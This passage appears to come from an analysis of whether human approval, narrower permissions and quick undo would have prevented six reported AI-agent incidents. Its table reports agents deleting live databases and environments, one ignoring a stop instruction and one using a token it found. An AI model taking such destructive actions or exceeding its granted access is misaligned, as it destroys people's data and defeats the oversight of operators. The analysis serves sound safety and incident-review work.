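These cases became public because something went wrong badly enough to attract attention. When a reviewer refuses an agent's request to delete a database, there is no outage to report. Nobody publishes the number of agent changes that went well, with or without a person's approval.

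In four of the six cases (Cost Explorer, Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS), the agent acted without a second person's approval, and in one, Moonwell, people reviewed and approved the change. Whether this suggests that approval prevents failures depends on how much of their work on live systems agents do without a second person's approval, which is unknown. If they do four-fifths of it that way, the failures are in proportion, and approval would seem to prevent nothing. If they do half of it that way, the same cases would suggest that approval cuts the failure rate by three-quarters. Even if the share were known, five cases would be too few for a reliable estimate.

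Companies also choose which failures to explain. AWS publishes a full post-mortem for only about one incident a year, according to The Stack. Public incident databases don't necessarily have better information. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), the entry on Cost Explorer, draws on five articles, including Amazon's own rebuttal, and gives only an approximate date. An automated classifier has marked AI as the main cause, which Amazon disputes, so anyone who counted such entries by cause would be relying on the Financial Times' version of events.

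Hindsight also makes approval look more effective than it would have been, because we now know what a deletion destroyed. The approver might have seen the request as one of a hundred that day and, if Eric Brandwine of Amazon is right about how quickly people stop paying attention, might have approved it unread.

The judgments in the table assume that the published accounts are accurate and that a second approver would have been paying attention.

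| Case | What the agent did | Which gates existed and which were missing | Merge review | Second person's approval | Narrower permissions | Quick undo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database | An instruction to stop, with nothing to enforce it | No effect | Would probably have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Limited the loss, since the data was recoverable | TechTarget |
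| AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025 | Reportedly deleted an environment with its operator's permissions | Prompts on by default, but possibly off; no second approval | No effect if the agent acted directly | Would probably have stopped it | Would have stopped it | Would have shortened the 13 hours | The Decoder; Amazon |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Ran a command that deleted the course platform | The owner could intervene; Terraform's confirmation was off | No effect | Might have stopped it if the approver saw what it would delete | Would probably have stopped it | Would have shortened the 24 hours | alexeyondata |
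| Moonwell, February 2026 | Helped write a faulty pull request | AI review, human review and a vote; no effective price check | Failed | Failed | No effect | Would have reduced the loss | Rekt |
| Amazon's shopping site, early 2026 | Gave wrong advice, which an engineer followed | Not public | Unknown | Might have stopped it if the approver knew the wiki was outdated | Limits on the engineer's action might have reduced the harm | Unknown | Amazon |
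| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a database with a token it had found | Written rules for the agent; no confirmation or delay at the hosting company | No effect | Would probably have stopped it | Would have stopped it if the token couldn't delete production storage | Would have prevented most of the harm | Crane; Abdelwahab |
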